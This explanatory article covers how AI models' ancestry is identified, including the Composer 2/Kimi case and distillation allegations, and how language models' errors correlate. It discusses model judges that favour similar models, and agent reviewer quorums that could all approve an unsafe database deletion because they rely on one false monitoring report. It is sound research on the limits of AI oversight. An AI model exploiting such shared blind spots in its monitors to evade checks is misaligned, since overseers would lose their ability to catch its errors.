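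Within a day, Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, conceded that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base, which he said accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), adding that Cursor used Kimi through a host, Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named Kimi K2.5 and said that Cursor had picked it after testing candidate base models on coding knowledge and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code.

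A label revealed Composer 2's base model, not its writing style. Cursor could easily have changed that label, as Rakuten could have changed the one in its configuration file. The label was strong evidence because Cursor had no reason to call its model Kimi unless it was built on Kimi, but it was the companies' statements that confirmed the link. It is unclear whether a behavioral test would have found it. Such tests are least reliable after extensive retraining, and if Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on further training as the base model had taken.

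Robinson's figure measures computing power, so it also doesn't show how much of Composer 2's behavior comes from Kimi. Customers may care about the model's ancestry regardless. According to a congressional report described by Faisal (2026) in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, Cursor has told lawmakers it may phase out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

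### When a model names the wrong maker

When asked who made them, assistants sometimes name a competitor, but this is poor evidence of which model they run on. In an early study of the problem, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), Li and colleagues found such identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. They compared the models' outputs, found no sign of copying, and attributed the mistakes to hallucination. A January 2026 paper found identity confusion in 11 of 41 models.

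A model may call itself ChatGPT for an innocent reason: if its pretraining pages include answers from OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek's did, it could learn that assistants tend to have that name. An operator can also put any name in the system prompt, so the name a product gives is weak evidence of the model underneath, even when it is correct.

### Allegations of distillation

The accusations US companies made in 2026 mostly concern training on their models' outputs, and the published evidence for them is of a different kind. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (reported by Constantin,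 *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot in September (reported by Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). US government agencies had accused six Chinese companies earlier that month.

China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the same newspaper, covers the June accusation. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions when the article was published. The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who described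 the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

Part of this reply doesn't address the accusation. Anthropic also describes distillation as a common and legitimate method that AI labs routinely use on their own models. It objects to labs taking Claude's answers through fake accounts, against its terms. Most of the evidence on whether that happened is in Anthropic's own logs, so outsiders can't easily check how the company linked the accounts to particular labs.

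Even accurate logs would show only that a lab collected answers. To show that it trained a model on them, an investigator would need the training data or clear traces in the model. The volumes are large enough to matter, since a small fraction as many examples was enough to reshape Olmo 3's Think model. Desai and colleagues found that detectors mistook Kimi K3's texts for Claude's, but this behavioral evidence is inconclusive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI in general.

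If the accusation against Moonshot is true and Kimi K2.5 was among the models that learned from Claude, Composer 2 may have inherited some of Claude's habits too. Cursor would have copied nothing from Anthropic and might not know where those habits came from.

### What an investigator can infer from a match

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and an investigator finds that the chatbot's fingerprint matches model A. The match is a good reason to ask model A, and other products thought to use it, the same question. If they recommend the same dose and unrelated models don't, a shared flaw is the likely explanation, and the investigator should warn the other operators before anyone has worked out exactly how the models are related.

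The match alone doesn't show that the chatbot runs A. The chatbot could run an adapted version of A, a sibling model or a model trained on A's answers. The match also doesn't show that the error came from A, since the pharmacy's system prompt, a faulty web page or the company's own fine-tuning could have caused it. The lack of a match wouldn't rule A out either, as Nvidia's Llama descendant shows.

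How much a match proves also depends on what else the investigator knows. A test as good as Stemma detects 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. If fifty models are equally likely to be the parent, a match with one of them raises its probability to about 64%. If a leaked label had already made that model 50% likely, the same match would raise the probability to about 99%.

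The investigator should ask the operator for the exact name and version of the model in use on the day of the incident, along with the system prompt and any documents the chatbot retrieved. The operator may have changed models since then, in which case a fingerprint taken now would identify the wrong one.

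## When errors count as correlated

If two rival pharmacies' chatbots recommend the same dangerous dose, they may share a flaw, or the question may be one that most models get wrong. To tell which, we need to know how often unrelated models would fail on the same question, and researchers disagree about that.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they give the same wrong answer. At least one model is therefore wrong on 30 questions. Someone comparing the answers would see the models disagree on 24 of the 30 and could look up the correct answers to those 24, but the comparison would not reveal the 6 errors the models share.

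Neither number shows by itself that the errors are correlated. If the errors were independent and every question were equally hard, both models would fail on about 4 questions (20% of 20%), so 10 joint failures is more than we would expect under those assumptions. To judge the 6 shared answers, we also have to assume how often two models that are both wrong would pick the same answer by chance.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) multiplies the two kinds of overlap. When at least one model errs, both err a third of the time (10/30), and when both err, they give the same answer 60% of the time (6/10). The product, 20%, is the rate of shared wrong answers. A low rate can mean that the models rarely fail together or that they give different wrong answers when they do, but only the first helps someone who needs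 at least one model to be right.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 12,032, mostly with ten options.

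| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement when both err | If wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |

In Kim and colleagues' third dataset, which they also used to simulate hiring, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and counted any difference from the human rating as a model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. If a person rated a resume too high, every accurate model would appear to have rated it too low.

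Random choice is also a low baseline for the leaderboards, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others. If one wrong option attracts 75% of wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each, two models that choose independently will agree on 59% of the questions they both get wrong (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). This is almost exactly the 60% agreement found on HELM, so that figure doesn't establish that the models have a common origin. Comparing two of these models' answers would still miss most of the errors on questions they both get wrong.

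Kim and colleagues used regression to find out why some pairs of models agree much more than others. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Their regression predicts that two HELM models from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong if both have average accuracy, 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate, and 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. On Hugging Face, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds only about 5 points. Ancestry may matter more there because the leaderboard includes many open models that people adapted from one another.

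The HELM result is more relevant to a company choosing between leading models. It suggests that buying the second model from a different developer adds little independence if both models are good.

### CAPA and the capability trend

Looking only at joint errors leaves out the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. An older measure, error consistency, includes them by counting how often two models are both right or both wrong, then correcting for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each 90% accurate match on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), while two that are each 50% accurate match on half. But error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match.

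Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fixed this with a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. For each question, this chance is the product of the two models' probabilities for an option, summed over all the options.

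For chance agreement, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option, and let k be the number of options. Then

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

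Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 80% to the correct answer on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is 0.31, so the models show 31% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

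Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. This worried them because developers increasingly use models to grade and supervise other models, and the supervisor may have the same blind spots. (They also found that model judges favor models similar to themselves.)

The trend could instead come from faulty test questions, which make up a larger share of a model's errors as the model gets more accurate. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, the answer key might be wrong for 20. Two weak models that independently miss 40% of the other 980 will both miss about 157 of them, so the faulty questions hardly matter. Two strong models that independently miss 3% will both miss about one. Nearly all their shared errors will be correct answers that were marked wrong. CAPA would give this pair a high similarity score because it corrects for accuracy but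 not for the peculiarities of particular questions.

### Tests on models from 2026

The models in these two studies all predate mid-2025. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models, errors on a mix of standard tests had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On the harder MMLU-Pro test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Errors were still correlated in 2026, and choosing models from different families reduced the correlation only slightly.

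Chen also gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. There were 17 problems (5.2%) that every model got wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%.

The prediction can fail because pairs don't contain enough information. Take three models, A, B and C, and four equally common types of question.

| Question type | Who fails in case 1 | Who fails in case 2 |
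|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | Nobody |
| 2 | Only A | A and B |
| 3 | Only B | A and C |
| 4 | Only C | B and C |

In both cases, each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, the rate expected if the two were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models fail together on 25% of questions in case 1 and never in case 2, compared with 12.5% if the three were fully independent. A low average correlation between pairs therefore does not rule out all the models failing at once.

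Seventeen problems is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of universal failure is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, though even the low end is above the prediction. Some of these failures could also be grading errors. A program graded the answers against a key, and an earlier version of Chen's grading program misjudged the accuracy of one wordy model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 26 percentage points. A faulty key or a grader that fails to recognize a correct answer would make it look as if every model had failed the problem.

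Multiple-choice tests distort the rate in the other direction. If fifteen models guess at random among four options, at least one of them will be right about 99% of the time, so universal failure is rare even when no model knows the answer. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions and asked for free answers, every model failed on 12.7% of them. People rarely give a chatbot four options, so the higher free-answer rate is probably closer to ordinary use.

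### Allowing for question difficulty

None of these measures shows why models fail together. The main objection to them is that some questions are simply harder than others.

Suppose a test is half easy questions and half hard ones. Two models each correctly answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. Within each half, their errors are independent.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Whole test |
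|---|---|---|---|
| Each model fails | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Both models fail | 1% | 49% | 25% |
| Predicted from failure rates in that column | 1% | 49% | 16% |

Given their overall accuracy, we would expect both models to fail on 16% of questions if their errors were independent, but they fail together on 25%. The correlation between their errors is 0.375, and it disappears when we look at easy and hard questions separately. Difficulty accounts for the correlation, as the hidden coin does in the dice example.

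Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much this matters in real data. (Garg also worked on the original leaderboard study.) They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. In its simplest form,

probability of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each model has an ability. Each question has a value d, which is higher for easier questions, and a value a, which sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Once these numbers are fixed, the formula treats the models' errors as independent. Any remaining correlation is agreement that ability and difficulty don't explain.

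Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to answers from slightly more models on the same two leaderboards. When they held difficulty constant, the correlations were as strong as in earlier work. When they let difficulty vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

They treated each answer option as a separate item, so their measure of difficulty also includes which wrong options models tend to choose. If every model chooses the same myth, the formula attributes the agreement to a tempting option and doesn't count it as excess. That is reasonable if the option is tempting because the question is badly worded, which would mislead anyone. But if the models all learned the myth from the same websites, the formula leaves out the kind of shared flaw that people worry about.

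Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found a similar drop with answers from 395 models to 27,842 questions. The median CAPA score was 0.498, but the median remaining correlation was −0.018 after a similar adjustment for difficulty. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to compare, so Zinner gave 1,500 new questions to ten models. This test found a small positive dependence of 0.068 between families, with an interval that excluded zero. The groups of models that failed together had almost no relation to which companies made them, which fits the small gap between families that Chen measured. Zinner has released summary-level evidence but not the individual answers, so outsiders can't fully check these results.

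Numerical estimates also help distinguish correlated errors from shared difficulty, because they show whether a model guessed too high or too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly, and measured their errors in powers of ten. The models tended to miss in the same direction, whereas we would expect a question that was merely hard to lead some models to guess too high and others too low. Two models' average errors on each question had a typical correlation of 0.83. Questions at the high and low extremes inflate that figure, and all 15 models also pulled their estimates towards about a million. After the researchers allowed for both, the correlation was still between 0.60 and 0.69.

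These models therefore tend to choose the same wrong answers as well as miss the same questions. The cause could be similar training text, or something about the questions that would also mislead people. Errors in the answer key aren't the main cause, since an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions and removing them changed little. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and ran with their thinking modes off, so the correlation may be stronger or weaker in the best current systems.

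### How a uniform population hides its sameness

Jo and colleagues point out a weakness in their difficulty adjustment. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so they estimate difficulty from how many models get the question wrong.

If ten identical copies of one model take a test, either all ten are right or all ten are wrong on every question. The formula will rate every question as very easy or very hard, and these difficulties will account for all the agreement. The copies will therefore look independent, even though they are completely dependent.

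Jo and colleagues found something similar in real data. When they fitted the formula only to OpenAI's models on HELM, the leftover correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other companies, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. The other models got some of the questions that OpenAI's models missed right, which showed that those questions weren't hard for every model.

The researchers repeated the test with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty programs of one type, called random forests, seemed unrelated when analysed as a group on their own. The researchers saw the similarity only after they added other types of program, including 25 artificial ones whose successes were random.

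The HELM models may therefore be independent once we allow for difficulty, or they may all be so alike that the adjustment hides their similarity. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. The Hugging Face leaderboard has a wider range of models, and its results are clearer. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. These roughly matched the models' makers and families, rather than strengths in different subjects. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

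Tieman and Markou instead estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance from how often the rest of their 38 models coincide when wrong on the same question. This accounts for wrong options that many models choose, and tests whether a pair shares more wrong answers than is normal for the group. They then compared the models' answers to unrelated open-ended requests, using a file compressor to measure how much structure two models' texts had in common. Pairs whose texts had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even among pairs with similar accuracy whose texts were equally close in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Some pairs are therefore more independent than others, and outsiders can partly predict which. But an error that all 38 models share becomes part of the baseline, so this method can't detect it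 either.

### A null model that explains everything

A null model is an assumption about how independent models would behave, and the formula with one ability and one difficulty is only one possibility. A more detailed null model might give each model separate abilities in mathematics, law and medicine. Jo and colleagues prove that adding detail has no natural stopping point, because for any pattern of right and wrong answers from any number of models, the errors are independent under some null model.

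Two models, A and B, are enough to illustrate the proof. We can sort the questions into four types by result: both models are right, only A is right, only B is right, or both are wrong. Within each type, each model's result is certain, so knowing A's result doesn't help predict B's. The errors are therefore independent given the type, as the theorem requires.

This explanation is empty because we defined the types by the results. For m models, it can need as many as 2^m types, which for Chen's 67 models is more than 100 billion billion. Less extreme null models can have the same fault. As Jo and colleagues added more kinds of ability, the leftover correlation shrank towards zero on both leaderboards. Some of those abilities might be real skills. Others might amount to descent from a particular base model, and a null model that includes descent will explain away the correlation that researchers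 are looking for.

### Which standard for which purpose

Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose null models for theoretical reasons and then check whether their conclusions hold under several plausible ones. Which null models are plausible depends on the question.

If two chatbots give a patient the same dangerous answer about a dose, the danger is the same whether or not the question was hard. For that patient, the figure that matters in the two-model example is the 25% of questions on which both models fail. Someone deciding how much to trust a second opinion needs the chance that the second model fails when the first one has, which is 62.5% (25/40). Using the second model's overall failure rate of 40% would overstate its value as a safeguard.

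An investigator testing whether chatbots share a flawed ancestor needs to account for how difficult the questions are. The Stemma provenance test does this by looking for wrong answers that unrelated models rarely give.

If question difficulty explains all the joint failures, a hospital that replaced its second model with another of the same ability would do no better on average, and it should look for a stronger model or ask a pharmacist. But difficulty here means only difficulty for the models in the sample. If pharmacists find the same questions easy, the models may all lack the same knowledge, and a model trained on better medical sources might not share their failures. Comparing the models with human experts would help separate these cases, but the leaderboard studies don't include such a comparison.

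Even a single model's errors can look independent or correlated in the same data, depending on how they are compared. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked one model the same question many times, its answers scattered independently around its usual error on that question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Across all the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. So although repeated answers don't influence one another, asking again is little protection, because the model will probably make much the same error.

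### Competition as a source of shared errors

Researchers usually look for the cause of correlated errors in shared data, ancestry or training methods. In *The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Roth (2026) argues that competition can explain them even when models share neither training data nor architecture. In finance, the efficient market hypothesis implies that easy profits don't last, because traders compete for them. Applied to AI, it implies that simple combinations of cheap models should do little better than the best single model at the same price.

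Suppose three cheap models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and a single model that costs as much as all three together answers 82% correctly. If the cheap models' errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be right 89.6% of the time, and anyone could sell that vote as a better product for the same price. If nobody can find such a combination, the cheap models' errors must be correlated.

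The overlap must be even greater if buyers can reliably pick out a correct answer. With independent errors, at least one of the three models would be right on 99.2% of questions. For the combination to do no better than 82%, all three must fail together on at least 18% of questions. Each fails on only 20%, so they would share almost all their errors.

Roth proves results of this kind for three ways of combining models. If voting offers no bargain, models that a buyer can afford together must concentrate their mistakes on a small share of questions, with a large "hard core" that is difficult for all of them. If sending each question to the most suitable model offers no bargain, no model can be much better than the others at a common, recognisable type of question. If picking out correct answers offers no bargain, the models must all fail on nearly the same questions. Roth checked commercial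 models quarter by quarter on MMLU, the test used by HELM, and found only small gains from combining them, along with the predicted hard core and lack of specialists.

The argument shows what must be true of models in an efficient market, but the cause could run the other way. If models fail alike because they learned from the same web pages, combining them will bring little gain however much their makers compete. Competition could plausibly add to the overlap, since a company that sees a rival doing better at, say, tax questions has a reason to train its own model on them. We would expect the MMLU results under either explanation. The difficulty objection also applies, because Jo and colleagues' formula would attribute errors on questions that every model gets wrong to difficulty.

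The strongest of the three results also depends on a cheap and reliable way to recognise correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, the best of Chen's 15 models scored 85%, but for 97% of the questions, at least one model was right. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and running 15 models is expensive. Still, a gap that large can persist in a competitive market if buyers can't tell which model to believe.

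## When models check or outvote one another

Buyers who can't tell which model to believe can ask another one. Developers use models to grade other models' answers, to vote on hard questions and to approve the actions of software agents. A second model only helps if it catches the first one's errors.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and they give the same answer to a new question.

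| Correlation between their errors | How often they agree | How often the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

If the errors are independent, agreement cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 20% to 6%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, agreement only cuts the risk to 14%, and agreement between identical copies doesn't reduce it at all. More correlated models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

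### The effective number

The effective number is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as a group of correlated ones. It comes from asking how much the group's average error varies. If each of N models has errors with variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For n independent models, it is v/n. The two are equal when

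n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.68 are equivalent to 10/7.12, or about 1.4, independent models. As the number of models grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand of these models would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

The formula comes from survey sampling and assumes that every model has the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation. It also describes only the random variation that averaging can reduce. If every model overestimates a quantity by 10%, their average will too, however many models we add.

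Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When they altered a dataset so that one group of models erred together, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority became less reliable.

### A market made of copies

In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price reflects their combined view. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) ran such markets with copies of Llama 3.1 8B as the traders. Each question offered one correct and one incorrect answer from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A trader bet on an answer when it was more confident in that answer than the market price implied.

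In separate tests of four small open models, copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, the figure used in the example above. For different models, the correlation was 0.40. At that level, ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

A ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The paper's text and one of its tables disagree about whether every agent in that market was honest, but a separate run with only honest agents scored a similar 68.0%. The margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that the market was worse than a single agent. Markets of 5 to 40 honest agents all scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, so adding agents brought no visible benefit.

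Begin and colleagues blame preference optimisation for correlated errors between copies of a model. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.80 after DPO. We would expect this if DPO makes a model's most likely answers even more likely, since a model that nearly always gives the same answer also repeats its mistakes. Preference optimisation may not make different companies' models err together, however. When Hossain and colleagues gave three different open models a short round of similar training, the error correlation in the group fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

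### Models as judges

A model that judges other models' answers without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. It tends to misgrade questions it would have gotten wrong itself, accepting wrong answers that match its own and rejecting correct ones.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect by using the most accurate model from each company on the HELM leaderboard as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

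For example, suppose a judge that is right on 80% of four-option questions grades a model that is right on 60%.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 48% | 55% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3% | 9% |
| Score the judge awards | 51% | 64% |

With independent errors, the judge would underrate the model by 9 points. In the correlated case, the judge and the model are both wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, as on HELM, so the judge overrates the model by 4 points. The same judge would give a perfect model only 80%, because the model would lose a mark on every question the judge gets wrong.

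This experiment only compares answers. A judge that reads another model's explanation might notice a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by having nine judges read 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions and mark each one right or wrong without an answer key. They used CAPA to measure how similar each judge was to each model, based on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

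All nine judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. For instance, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, at 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

Part of that correlation arises because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. Some leaderboards exclude the judge from the rankings to avoid self-preference, but these results suggest that isn't enough, because a judge can also favor models similar to it.

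Newer models are more accurate judges, but their errors overlap more. Hossain and colleagues asked panels of models to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs with known preferences.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
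| All of the above and three Gemini models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading judges come from different companies, yet they all erred 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the reference labels. The panel with the lowest effective number also had the best majority vote, so effective number alone is not enough to choose a panel.

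Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes can make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues used ten judging set-ups built from the five small models and drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs. A test that counted every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each answer pair once.

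Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of these correlated errors. Adjusting for how hard the small judges found each pair left the correlation between the leading judges almost unchanged. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and 100 people had labeled each pair. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges, and difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap.

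However, the answer key was the majority answer among people, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Difficulty also matters more in other tasks. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of one model on the card game Hanabi and attributed most of their shared errors to difficulty.

A panel can still be useful when it is worth only a few independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judging set-ups was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed every individual judge. Kohli, however, found that the best single judge matched or beat the full panel.

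### Correlated forecasts

Forecasters often combine several opinions because they can't know outcomes in advance. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Dropping questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

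This measure can be high even when the forecasters' judgment is sound. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss. Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the human figures come from earlier research on different questions. A clearer sign of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

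Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had spread to human forecasts. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts later moved slightly towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear effect from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. It also measured forecast changes only up to early 2023, before any of the three tested models existed.

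Across five topics, the crowd's biases before ChatGPT closely matched the models', with a correlation of 0.87. Five topics are too few to be sure, but the models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, someone who asks a model to check a hunch may be consulting a source with the same bias.

### Shared evidence

A vote can also fail because every model read the same false document. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) examines groups of software agents that must approve risky actions. In one example, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database, and a monitoring tool falsely reports that nobody is using it. Three reviewers who rely on that report could all approve the deletion. If two of them had checked network traffic and the database's own records instead, they could have seen that the copy was in use and outvoted the third.

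In He and Yu's measure, a group's resilience is the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five and one outdated data feed reaches three reviewers, the group's resilience is one. Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals can't raise it, because the same three can approve the action. To raise it, the group needs separate sources of evidence or a different voting rule.

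In the simulations, at least two of the three reviewers in each group had to approve an action. The table shows how often a group approved an unsafe action after one source of evidence had failed.

| Reviewers | Same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Different models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

He and Yu's simulation shows how shared evidence can defeat a vote, but not how often this happens in practice. The reviewers were simulated, not real models, and they failed at preset rates without any flaw shared through training. The simulation could therefore hardly have found a benefit from using different models, so its figures don't show that doing so is pointless.

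*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 prediction-market questions. For each question, the models read the same packet of up to ten web sources and decided how the question had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A majority vote was right 82.9% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 82.4%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

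One question was whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted *Saturday Night Live* in a particular season. He had, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered no. A fourth model given the same sources would probably also have answered no, but a better search could have corrected all three.

Another question asked whether a US budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The sources pointed to cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Kota classes this as a shared bias in how the models read evidence, although a source confirming the law would probably have fixed this error too. Since the models never received separate packets, we can't tell how much of the correlation came from the evidence and how much from their training.

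Letting the models discuss their answers didn't help. When they read one another's reasoning before a final vote, accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota blames persuasive wrong arguments, but the discussion turned 45 right answers wrong and 43 wrong answers right, a net loss of only two. The models' first answers in that test must already have been worse, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of discussion.

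### When agreement is still informative

Agreement among correlated models can still be useful evidence. In Kota's test without discussion, unanimous answers were right 88.3% of the time and split decisions 57.8%. The figures for Kohli's nine judges were 90.9% and 63.1%. Independent judges as accurate as Kohli's would almost never have been unanimously wrong, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

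Disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask a person. If Kota's system had sent every split decision to a human expert, the expert would have seen about 89 of its 203 errors. The other 114 were unanimous, so the votes alone would not have distinguished them from correct answers. Adding the models' stated confidence helped. Unanimous answers given with high confidence were right 97.9% of the time, but they covered only 47% of the questions.

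Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends treating unanimity as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations. This makes sense for questions on which we expect competent people to differ. It would be a mistake as a general rule, because unanimous answers were more reliable than split ones in both experiments.

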